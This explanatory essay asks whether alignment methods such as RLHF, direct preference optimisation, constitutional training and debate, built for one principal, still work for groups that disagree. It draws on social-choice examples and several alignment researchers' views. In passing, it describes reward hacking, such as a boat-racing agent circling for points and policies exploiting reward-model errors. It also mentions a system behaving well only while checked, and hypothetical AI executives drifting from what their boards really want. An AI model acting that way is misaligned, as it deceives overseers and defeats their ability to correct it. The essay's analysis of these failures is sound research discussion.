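# Whether alignment techniques built to serve one person also work for groups

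## How models are aligned, and what changes when people disagree

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend. For the language models behind chatbots and AI agents, most of this work happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text from the internet. A pretrained model has learned a lot, but it will continue any kind of text, whether a recipe or a rant. Alignment methods make it more likely to give the responses people want.

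Different people want different responses, though. A system's principal is the person or body whose wishes it should serve, and its target is whatever its developers align it to: one user's wishes, a company's written rules, or the preferences of a population. Researchers developed the main methods to teach a model the judgments of one principal, or one typical principal. Some researchers hold that this matters little because the methods are target-agnostic, meaning they work equally well whatever target a developer gives them. Others think the methods need adjusting for groups whose members disagree, or that groups need new methods. Much of that dispute depends on how the methods work in detail.

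### The standard pipeline

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing a person pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asking which was better. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task where success is hard to define with a formula.

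In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs in which one response is preferred to the other.

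The pairs serve to train a reward model, a second model that learns to give any response a score. Getting from "which is better" to a score takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses to it, and r(x, y) is the score, which represents how much the person values y. The left-hand side is the chance that the person picks y over y′. The number β is choice sharpness, or how reliably someone picks the response they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the response with the higher score. The InstructGPT formula has no separate β, which amounts to setting it to 1. Equal scores then give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to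 make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

The last step trains the language model itself against those scores. Its policy π, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt, changes so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

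The expectation 𝔼 is the average score of the model's responses over many prompts. The term after the minus sign is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they are the same, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model trained too hard to raise the score starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

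This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by e<sup>r(x,y)/λ</sup> and rescales the results so that they add up to one. When λ is small, modest differences in score produce large differences in probability.

The method worked well by the contractors' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

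### Three other methods

Direct preference optimisation removes the need for a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the scores, and solves for the scores. The score r(x, y) equals λ log(π(y|x)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so that term cancels. This gives a loss on the policy itself, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, a policy can still express any set of scores consistent with Bradley-Terry, up to the prompt-only term. The method is simpler to run, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption about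 how people choose.

Constitutional training keeps the pipeline but has an AI model do some of the comparing. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles in plain English. A model answered prompts that were likely to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answers using a randomly chosen principle, and revised them. A pretrained model then learned from the revisions. In a second stage, an AI model compared pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices replaced the human labels for harmlessness, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. Reward modelling and reinforcement learning then went ahead as before. Under this scheme, people's disagreements become disagreements about what the principles should say. Bai and colleagues say that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger set of stakeholders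 should redo them, which a later project, Collective Constitutional AI, tried with members of the public. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that principles specific enough to be useful carry at least some of their designers' own preferences.

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, proposed for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe two AI systems, each trained to win, that answer a question and then take turns making short statements before a human judge picks the winner. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues also proved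 that, with perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger than what such a judge could solve alone. The judge in that proof is one fixed function that returns true or false. Results with real judges are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges move towards the truth, while weaker AI judges did not benefit comparably in most settings and sometimes got worse.

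### Where the pipeline assumes one person

Christiano and colleagues referred to a single "human overseer" and treated the score as a hidden quantity that explains that person's judgments. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. This seems right for a backflip, because most people recognize a good one, and someone who picks the worse clip has probably misclicked.

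People can disagree about the best answer to an open-ended question. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so the data seldom show whether a second would have chosen differently. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), using a single score implies that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting labels are noisy readings of one underlying truth.

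*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented population, 50% want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. Suppose that the first and last camps have exemptions as their second choice, and the middle camp prefers broad expansion to no change. If everyone compares the answers in pairs, broad expansion and exemptions tie, and each beats current access by 80% to 20%. With β at 1, Bradley-Terry fits these figures perfectly by giving the two kinds of expansion equal scores and current access a score about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) lower.

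The same figures would come from one person who likes both kinds of expansion equally and picks current access by mistake one time in five. Unless somebody records who gave which answer, the comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. Policy training then amplifies the gap. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gave all three answers equally often, the trained model gives each expansion answer about a million times for every time it argues for current access. That is the right result if the 20% were mistakes, but if they were a fifth of the city, training has almost eliminated their view from the model's answers.

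Fitting one score to conflicting judgments is a kind of aggregation because it combines many people's judgments into one. Halpern and colleagues show that this method behaves much like the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, though nobody chose the method as a voting rule.

### Three things a model could do with disagreement

Pluralistic alignment tries to treat disagreement as part of the target instead of as noise, but that leaves open what the model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three objectives, and the car-free streets example can illustrate all of them.

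A model could present the range of views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the streets, such a model would lay out all three positions. An answer belongs in the range if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and deciding badly creates false balance.

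A model could instead follow a stated perspective, an approach called steerable pluralism. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would reason from that priority and stick to it. This approach risks stereotyping people, since those who share a label such as a nationality or a religion disagree among themselves. This objective stays closest to the one-person case, because each stated perspective works rather like a separate principal. Ouyang and colleagues suggested similar models, which different groups could condition on their own preferences, but noted that these might still affect everyone else.

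A model could also match the shares of opinion in a population, which is called distributional pluralism. Asked the same question many times, it would favour broad expansion in 50% of its answers, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20%. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd in an adviser. Rafailov and colleagues, writing about alignment in general, give a good reason why: a model should learn that half of all people believe some misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers.

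Standard alignment seems to make models worse at matching the share of people who give each answer. Sorensen and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, before and after alignment, and compared their answers with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Every aligned version was further from the human answers than its pretrained counterpart. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 and American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53. A personality questionnaire showed the same pattern except in GPT-3. These tests were small, used models that are now old, and don't isolate the cause, but the change is in the direction we would expect from a single score and a small λ.

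The three objectives can also conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues doubt that one model can always meet them all. Research has not spread evenly over them. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed work public by October 14, 2026 and collected 70 studies on pluralistic alignment and its neighbours. Of these, 29 stated both an objective and a real human population to measure it against. Some did so for more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

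| Objective | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Follow a stated perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Match a population's shares | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Each study had only one coder, the 41 studies outside the table include well-known ones, and one of the four entries for covering the range of views could arguably go under matching shares. Wu and Bodhwani do not treat the table as a census of the field. Still, recoding a study or two would not close the gap between that category's total of 4 and the other two totals. Evidence about covering the range of views is thin, and none of the eligible studies examines which views a particular country or subgroup would regard as reasonable.

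### What it means for a technique to transfer

The claim that an alignment technique transfers from one person to a group can have three meanings, and each requires different evidence.

The least demanding standard is that the procedure runs, meaning that developers can train on data from many people and get a usable model. RLHF has met this standard from the start of its use in chatbots, since InstructGPT was trained on data from about 40 people who often disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The drop was small, but all the contractors had passed the same screening test, which included a check on how well they agreed with the researchers. RLHF also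 runs when the objective is explicitly pluralistic. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used it to train a single small model to cover the range of views, where an earlier system had needed several models and another to merge their outputs.

A technique's guarantees are that it will find its target if certain assumptions hold. For reward models and direct preference optimisation, the central assumption is Bradley-Terry, and a group can violate it even when each member is consistent. In the city example, suppose the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20% but some second choices change. The exemptions camp now prefers current access to broad expansion, and the current-access camp now prefers broad expansion to exemptions, because it wants no exceptions if streets must close. Broad expansion then beats exemptions by 70% to 30%, and exemptions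 beat current access by 80% to 20%. Scores that fit both results would predict that broad expansion beats current access about 90% of the time, but the two tie. No set of scores reproduces all three results, so there are no true scores for training to recover, and the guarantee does not apply. Debate's theorem raises a similar question because it assumes one fixed judge, who has no obvious counterpart in a panel that splits.

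In the most demanding sense, a technique works for a group if it serves the group as well as it would serve one person. For one person, the test is whether the model gives the response that person would choose. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no system can match everyone's preferences at once in a group. If the city wants a single recommendation on its streets, some residents will lose under any method, so their loss is not in itself a fault in RLHF. A fairer test compares the result with the best that any method could have done for the same people, and what counts as best depends on the objective. With the original second choices, the procedure ran and the scores fitted every comparison exactly, but the model almost stopped arguing for current access. This result is easy to defend if the model must recommend one policy, because 80% of residents ranked current access last, but it fails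 as an account of what residents think.

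## The view that the same techniques serve any target

Someone who thinks the same alignment methods work for any target can accept the car-free streets example without blaming the method. The developers asked for one score per answer, and training produced the policy that those scores imply. On this view, choosing a target is separate from training a model to meet it, so if the developers wanted an account of what residents think, they should have chosen a different target.

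In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, called this view the "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. According to Gabriel, some who hold it also conclude that the philosophical questions can wait. Gabriel questioned the thesis because the way researchers build AI agents may limit which values they can encode, but allowed that it may point to a sound design principle, that AI should be compatible with a wide range of values.

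The researchers who come closest to the simple thesis hold narrower versions of it. The general argument behind them goes roughly like this:

1. The hardest problems in alignment arise whatever the target is.
2. A group's decision can take the same form as one person's: a label, a score or a text.
3. So progress in aligning AI with one target is progress in aligning it with any other.

### Failures that every target shares

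The main failures plausibly don't depend on the target. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went round in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. A committee that wanted the boat to finish would have had the same problem as one person.

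Other failures look similar whether a system serves a group or one person. A chatbot trained to follow a city's policy may stop following it on prompts unlike those in its training data, and a chatbot trained to please a single user may fail in the same way. A system that behaves well only while someone is checking is as dangerous to a council as to a person. Gabriel also lists the problem of evaluating agents whose abilities far exceed our own. A vote doesn't solve this problem, because counting council members' guesses won't help much if none of them can tell whether an AI-designed traffic plan will work.

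A failure that occurs with every target can still be worse with some. Reward hacking exploits the reward model's mistakes, and a divided group makes some mistakes more likely. Suppose that 55% of a population prefers one response and 45% prefers another. If 21 people drawn at random each compare the two, the less popular response wins about a third of the time. If one person who picks the better response 95% of the time makes all 21 comparisons, the worse response almost never wins. So although the same failures occur with every target, the same amount of data or effort may not fix them.

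### Putting a group's decision in the same format

The argument gets most of its force from the claim about formats. Suppose the members of a group value responses according to their own scores u<sub>1</sub>, …, u<sub>n</sub>, and that they agree on a rule F for turning these into one group score, r<sub>G</sub>. The best policy under the standard pipeline is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_G(x,y)/\lambda}, \qquad r_G = F(u_1, \dots, u_n)$$

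This is the same exact solution as for one person, with the group's score r<sub>G</sub> in place of the person's score. The members' disagreements affect the policy only through F. Whatever engineers learn about training a model against a score, such as how to stop it from exploiting errors in the score, should therefore also apply to r<sub>G</sub>.

Swapping one target for another looks even easier when the target is written, because a constitution is a text whether one person or a parliament wrote it. *Constitutional AI Alignment*, a post about training models on such documents, describes how Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models grew from a bulleted list into a document of about 22,000 words. It quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses the constitution at various stages of training, with techniques that grew out of those it began using in 2023. So a developer can replace the text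 with a very different one and still train on it. This isn't a clean test of whether the same techniques serve any target, though, because Anthropic's training approach changed over the same period.

The pipeline needs a group's decisions to be as consistent as one person's would be, and not every voting rule ensures this. In the version of the streets example where no set of scores fits the residents' choices, a council might try to fix the problem by putting each pair of options to a vote, recording only the winner, and keeping the status quo if there is a tie. It would then choose broad expansion over exemptions, exemptions over current access, and current access over broad expansion. The resulting labels are in the right format and a reward model will train on them, but they form a cycle.

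The council could instead give each option two points for every resident who ranks it first and one for every resident who ranks it second. Broad expansion then averages 1.2 points per resident, exemptions 1.1 and current access 0.7, and one person with consistent preferences could have given those scores. Whether a group's decision can stand in for one person's depends on how the group decides. Once the group has a rule like this, the simple thesis looks plausible for every later step.

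### Intent alignment

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, separates the two jobs differently. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition, now usually called intent alignment, covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing but not figuring out which thing is right.

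Christiano gives the example of an assistant who buys H apples, believing that H likes them, when H prefers oranges. This assistant is aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted and was only wrong about which fruit H prefers. An aligned AI would also consider whether to ask H first, weighing how much the decision matters against how annoying the question would be.

The definition puts no limit on who H is, so it appeals to anyone who hopes one solution will serve every target. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano began with an AI that is trying to do "what you want it to do". His example of failure was an AI that wants paperclips when humanity wants to flourish, which applies the same definition with all of humanity as the "you".

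Intent alignment is harder to apply to a group, however. If H is one person, the assistant can ask whether H wants apples or oranges. If H is a city, half the residents may answer apples and half oranges, which leaves the meaning of "what H wants" unclear. Christiano admits that this phrase is even more problematic than "trying", and counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. A group's disagreements therefore fall at least partly within intent alignment, because somebody has to say what the group wants before a system can try to do it.

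Christiano's reasons for the narrow definition also fit poorly with the simple thesis. He thinks a broader definition would bring in many subproblems that are much less urgent and that probably need totally different techniques. This suggests that techniques for intent alignment could serve any operator whose wishes are definite, but not that they would help a divided group work out what its wishes are.

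### The exchange between Christiano and Critch

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks the field pays too much attention to the case of one person and one AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or system is the cause. In one, companies hand their management over to AI systems, which trade with one another so efficiently that they no longer need anything from outside. This "production web" gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

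In the discussion under the post, Christiano replied that good alignment between each AI and its own principal would basically prevent these outcomes. The companies in the story end up ruining their own shareholders, and Christiano considers this ordinary misalignment because the companies' AI systems know they could do something much better for the shareholders but don't do it.

In Critch's version of the same events, a board tells its AI chief executive to stop checking in for guidance because the meetings make the company slower than its rivals. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach a deal. Each AI is following instructions, and Critch mainly blames the boards' failure to bargain. Christiano did not accept this either. For Christiano, a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting ever further from what the board really wants is a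 central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

Critch and Christiano disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and wouldn't count research on social choice (how to turn many people's preferences into one decision) as alignment research. They also disagree about what researchers should do. In an earlier post, Critch scored research areas by how much they help to prevent human extinction, giving 7 out of 10 to computational social choice and 1 to preference learning. Christiano thought improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than technical work on social choice.

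Even if Christiano was right about the stories, the exchange only partly supports the simple thesis. The stories involve many AI systems, each with its own principal, whereas a chatbot trained on a divided population is one system with many principals. A commenter who agreed with Christiano that the stories showed ordinary misalignment still thought that aligning one AI with several users would take extra technical research, because somebody has to design a procedure for balancing the users' goals.

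Another commenter suggested that if alignment with one person works, people could delegate the group problems to their AI systems. One-person alignment would then lead to group alignment even if none of the techniques carried over. Critch had already called it a terrible idea to leave questions about social choice to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

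### Leike's plan for importing society's values

Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, offered a more concrete plan in March 2023 while working on alignment at OpenAI. He presents *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) as a personal idea and not necessarily the company's view. He argues that systems like ChatGPT cannot avoid questions of value. They already have to respond when someone asks for a racist joke or wants to discuss abortion, and in future they may help decide which research to pursue or which drugs are safe to approve.

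The plan borrows from deliberative democracy, in which a small group that resembles the wider population discusses an issue before reaching a view. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. In outline, the plan works as follows:

1. Mini-publics deliberate on a range of value questions, and developers record what they say and conclude.
2. Developers train a language model on these records until it can imitate the deliberations.
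3. When a new value question comes up, the model simulates a deliberation about it, and the conclusion guides how AI systems behave.

Real mini-publics are too slow and expensive to convene for every awkward question a chatbot receives, but simulating one costs little more than generating the text. The subtitle describes the plan as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, an older idea in AI safety that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

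The plan uses ordinary training. A model would learn to imitate discussions, just as GPT-3 learned to imitate contractors' answers in the first stage of InstructGPT. Nearly everything specific to groups happens before training, when somebody recruits the members and runs the meetings, so the plan is a good illustration of the view that the same techniques serve any target. Developers could also test the plan fairly easily by withholding the records of some real mini-publics from training and checking whether the model predicts their conclusions.

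Passing that test would be hard because two mini-publics may reach different conclusions on the same question, so the model has to learn how often groups reach each conclusion. Sorensen and colleagues found that aligned models were worse than their pretrained versions at matching the spread of human opinion. A model with that fault could simulate groups that agree with one another too readily, leaving out the minority that a real group would hear from.

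Even an accurate simulation might fall short. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) identifies six values that democratic institutions serve, some of them unrelated to the quality of decisions. It argues that language models can serve some democratic functions but cannot, even in principle, serve others. If it matters that citizens make a decision themselves, a correct forecast of what they would have decided is no substitute. However, Leike had the more modest aim of proposing something that developers could build in the medium term and that would greatly improve on the current situation. When a company's staff would otherwise choose the principles on their own, a decent imitation of public deliberation could well be an improvement.

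### What would count against the view

None of these positions implies that choosing the values is easy. Leike called questions about human values complex and potentially very polarising, and Christiano treated finding the right thing to do as a separate problem. The view also doesn't imply that an AI aligned with its operator will be good for anyone else. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also covers its effects on wider groups and society. They hold that the two need different solutions. A company is a group, but an AI can be directly aligned with it by obeying its chief executive, regardless of how this affects people outside the company.

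The success of alignment methods so far is weak evidence that the same techniques serve any target. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, writes that most earlier alignment work assumed that preferences are monolithic. Good results under that assumption don't show much about how well the methods work for groups whose members disagree.

A fairer test would train three models with the same pipeline and the same number of comparisons: one on a single person's labels, one on the decisions of a group with a consistent scoring rule, and one on the pooled labels of people who never agreed on a rule. Researchers could then measure how often each model exploits its reward model, how well it handles unfamiliar prompts, and how close it comes to its target. If only the model trained on pooled labels did badly, a defender of the simple thesis could reasonably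 attribute that to the missing rule. The results would count much more strongly against the thesis if the model trained on the group's consistent decisions also did clearly worse than the model trained on one person's labels.

If defenders blamed every bad result on the choice of target, no evidence could count against their thesis. Picking a better target helps only if the developers' data contain the information it requires, and the anonymous comparisons in the streets example could not distinguish a minority from mistakes. The thesis needs only a small amendment if collecting names along with the labels solves this problem, but it fails at that stage of the pipeline if developers also need a different loss function or a different kind of model.

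## The views that techniques must be adjusted or replaced

Critics of the simple thesis disagree about how much has to change. Some would keep the training pipeline but have developers choose explicitly how to combine people's judgments, instead of leaving a hidden rule to emerge by accident. Others think that serving a group is a different kind of goal from serving one person, so a better rule won't be enough. People often confuse these positions because both start from the complaint that standard training averages disagreement away. The distinction matters because a developer could answer the milder criticism with a few changes to the data and the reward model.

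### Choosing the rule on purpose

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue for adjusting the pipeline. They call the usual pooling of labels "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". In their view, developers can't avoid aggregating preferences, so they may as well do it deliberately.

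The choice of rule can matter a lot. In one of their examples, 23 people rank three options, which could be three responses to a prompt:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A different option wins under each of three well-known rules. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and B comes first.

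The rule for combining ratings also affects how honestly people report them. Suppose someone thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, reporting 3 honestly gives a result of 5, while reporting 0 lowers it to 4, which is closer to what that person wants. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing. This problem doesn't arise with a single principal, whose rating isn't combined with anyone else's.

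Conitzer and colleagues mainly propose reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, which adds an aggregation step to RLHF. In the simplest version, each member of a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and a voting rule merges their rankings into one. The reward model trains on the merged ranking, and the later steps of RLHF stay the same.

Another version combines people's views later. A model ψ learns to predict how a person with features f, which might include age or place of residence, would rate a response. The developer then draws up N sets of features that resemble the whole population and combines the predicted ratings with a rule W:

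$$r_G(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y), \dots, \psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

This separates the people who supply labels from the people whose views count, and it lets the developer change the rule for combining ratings without collecting new data. Suppose 80% of a population would rate one response 9 and the other 20% would rate it 1, while the majority would rate a second response 7 and the minority would rate it 6. Averaging the ratings favours the first response, by 7.4 to 6.8, while choosing by the lowest rating favours the second, by 6 to 1.

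Conitzer and colleagues also sketch designs without reinforcement learning. A developer could hold a simulated election among candidate responses and train the model to imitate the winners, or hold the election each time a user asks something and return the winner. A voting rule that selects several winners could return three typical answers together, which comes close to presenting the range of views.

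A defender of the simple thesis can easily accept the jury version, because it only specifies the rule F that turns the members' scores into a group score. The version with ψ requires developers to record information about who gave each label and to give the reward model an extra input. That is a modest change if ψ works, but people with the same features often disagree, and Conitzer and colleagues proposed these designs without testing them. Research has since gone beyond proposals, and a 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes aggregation as a layer of the pipeline with its own failure modes, some of them provable, and many possible designs besides pooling.

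### Whether a score can protect rights

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. Act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that creates the greatest happiness, has the same structure. Other moral theories fit less easily. Some require only that everyone has enough of certain goods. Theories of rights hold that nobody may do certain things to a person, however much others would gain. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to test whether its reasons for acting would be valid for everyone.

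In the Future of Life Institute interview *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), the host, Lucas Perry, suggested that an AI trained to maximise happiness might discover, as many human utilitarians have, that the practical way to do it is to follow rules and cultivate virtues. Gabriel wasn't convinced that such an AI would come to respect rights, since many people think that things like human dignity matter in themselves.

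A better reply is that the score doesn't have to measure happiness. Suppose the group score is an average of ratings between 0 and 1, and developers subtract 3 from any response that violates someone's rights, for instance by revealing their medical records. Every violating response then scores at least 2 below every non-violating one, however much the public would enjoy reading it. With λ at 0.1, the exact solution for the best policy multiplies the odds of a violating response against any non-violating one by at most e<sup>−20</sup>, or about two in a billion. This isn't quite an absolute prohibition, but few human institutions come as close to one.

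However, somebody has to define what counts as a violation for the reward model. If most raters like reading other people's medical records, pooled ratings will train it to reward disclosing them. Gabriel makes a related point about constrained optimisation, which maximises a score within fixed limits. He considers it perhaps the most promising approach to rights, but notes that developers must specify the limits fully in advance and that systems tend to respect them only approximately. The argument therefore supports adding to the pipeline more than abandoning it. It could also apply to a single principal who believes in rights, although rights matter most when a majority would benefit from ignoring them.

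Gabriel's 2020 view that weighing reasons was well beyond most existing artificial agents is now dated, since today's language models discuss reasons fluently. More recently, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggested that a form of contractualism adapted to limited time and computing power, and centred on impartial deliberation, could guide an AI's moral thinking.

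### One principal or many

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) prefer to talk about delegation, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. They label each case by the number of people, then the number of systems. Single/single delegation has one of each. In multi/single delegation, several people share one system, as when a city runs one chatbot. Single/multi delegation has one person and several systems, and multi/multi has several of each.

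They treat alignment with "a multi-stakeholder system such as humanity" as hard to define, so they set the problem aside and ask whether people would survive the deployment of an AI too powerful for anyone to stop. They reason that people's preferences are poorly defined, changeable and in conflict, but that nearly everyone can agree on avoiding extinction. Critch likewise uses "alignment" only for getting an AI to do what a person or an institution wants.

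Defenders of the simple thesis could point to the word "institution". Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised well enough that an AI system could model it as one person. A council with a consistent scoring rule might qualify, which would turn multi/single delegation into single/single delegation. However, Critch and Krueger consider it an open research question when to treat an institution this way, and they give reasons to think an institution may not stay unified. Once a system becomes powerful, outsiders will want a share of control, and its creators may find that they disagree about how to use it.

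A group that agreed on a rule before training might therefore reject it afterwards. This counts against treating aggregation as something to finish before training, especially if the system is too powerful to retrain by the time the group changes its mind. If developers can still retrain it, they could use a new score, so the group's change of mind doesn't show that training on its score failed.

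How urgently techniques must be adjusted or replaced depends on how well people coordinate without technical help. Critch and Krueger cite examples of both success and failure. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. But rival firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden stock market crash in May 2010. Without predicting how well people will coordinate, Critch and Krueger conclude that it would be wise to prepare early for multi/multi delegation, in which multiple people delegate to multiple AI systems.

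### Norms instead of preferences

A more thorough attack on aggregation comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They begin with the best theoretical argument for it, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that people share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

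$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat every position as equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the theorem is about people's welfare, whereas alignment data record answers to whatever question the annotators saw. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Adding up these answers might be a fair guide to short-term enjoyment, but it leaves out legal and moral considerations, and a developer might sensibly give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, counting their votes equally when deciding what is harmful will leave it out. Giving more weight to the people most affected could be fairer and more accurate, since they tend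 to know more about the harm.

A different rule could fix the problems described so far, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the goal of building a single system that works out and maximises what humanity wants. They think that the calculation is intractable and that rival developers would have little incentive to build such a system. They propose many systems instead, each following norms that suit its role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm others.

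In the city with the car-free streets, this could remove the need for a single score. A personal assistant would help residents on any side write to the council, while a system that summarised the public consultation would report all three positions. Neither system would have to decide whether broad expansion is better than exemptions, which would remain the council's decision. Residents could also disagree about the norms, but training would have fewer disagreements to resolve.

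The best answer to this argument comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves, who say that existing methods already work roughly as they recommend, whatever their developers call them. Labellers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether it serves their own interests, so their judgments are evidence about a norm. Constitutional training states the norms outright. A defender of the simple thesis can therefore say that the proposal changes the target and leaves most of the techniques unchanged, which seems largely right. But this doesn't remove disagreement. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed even though they were judging the quality of answers, not voting for their own interests.

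### Justifying a system to the people it affects

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, argue that two popular alignment targets, human intentions and "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance to a system that deals with several parties in many settings. They also think the usual justifications for these targets are of the wrong kind, because they don't adequately address the need to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, similarly argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI don't give controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality.

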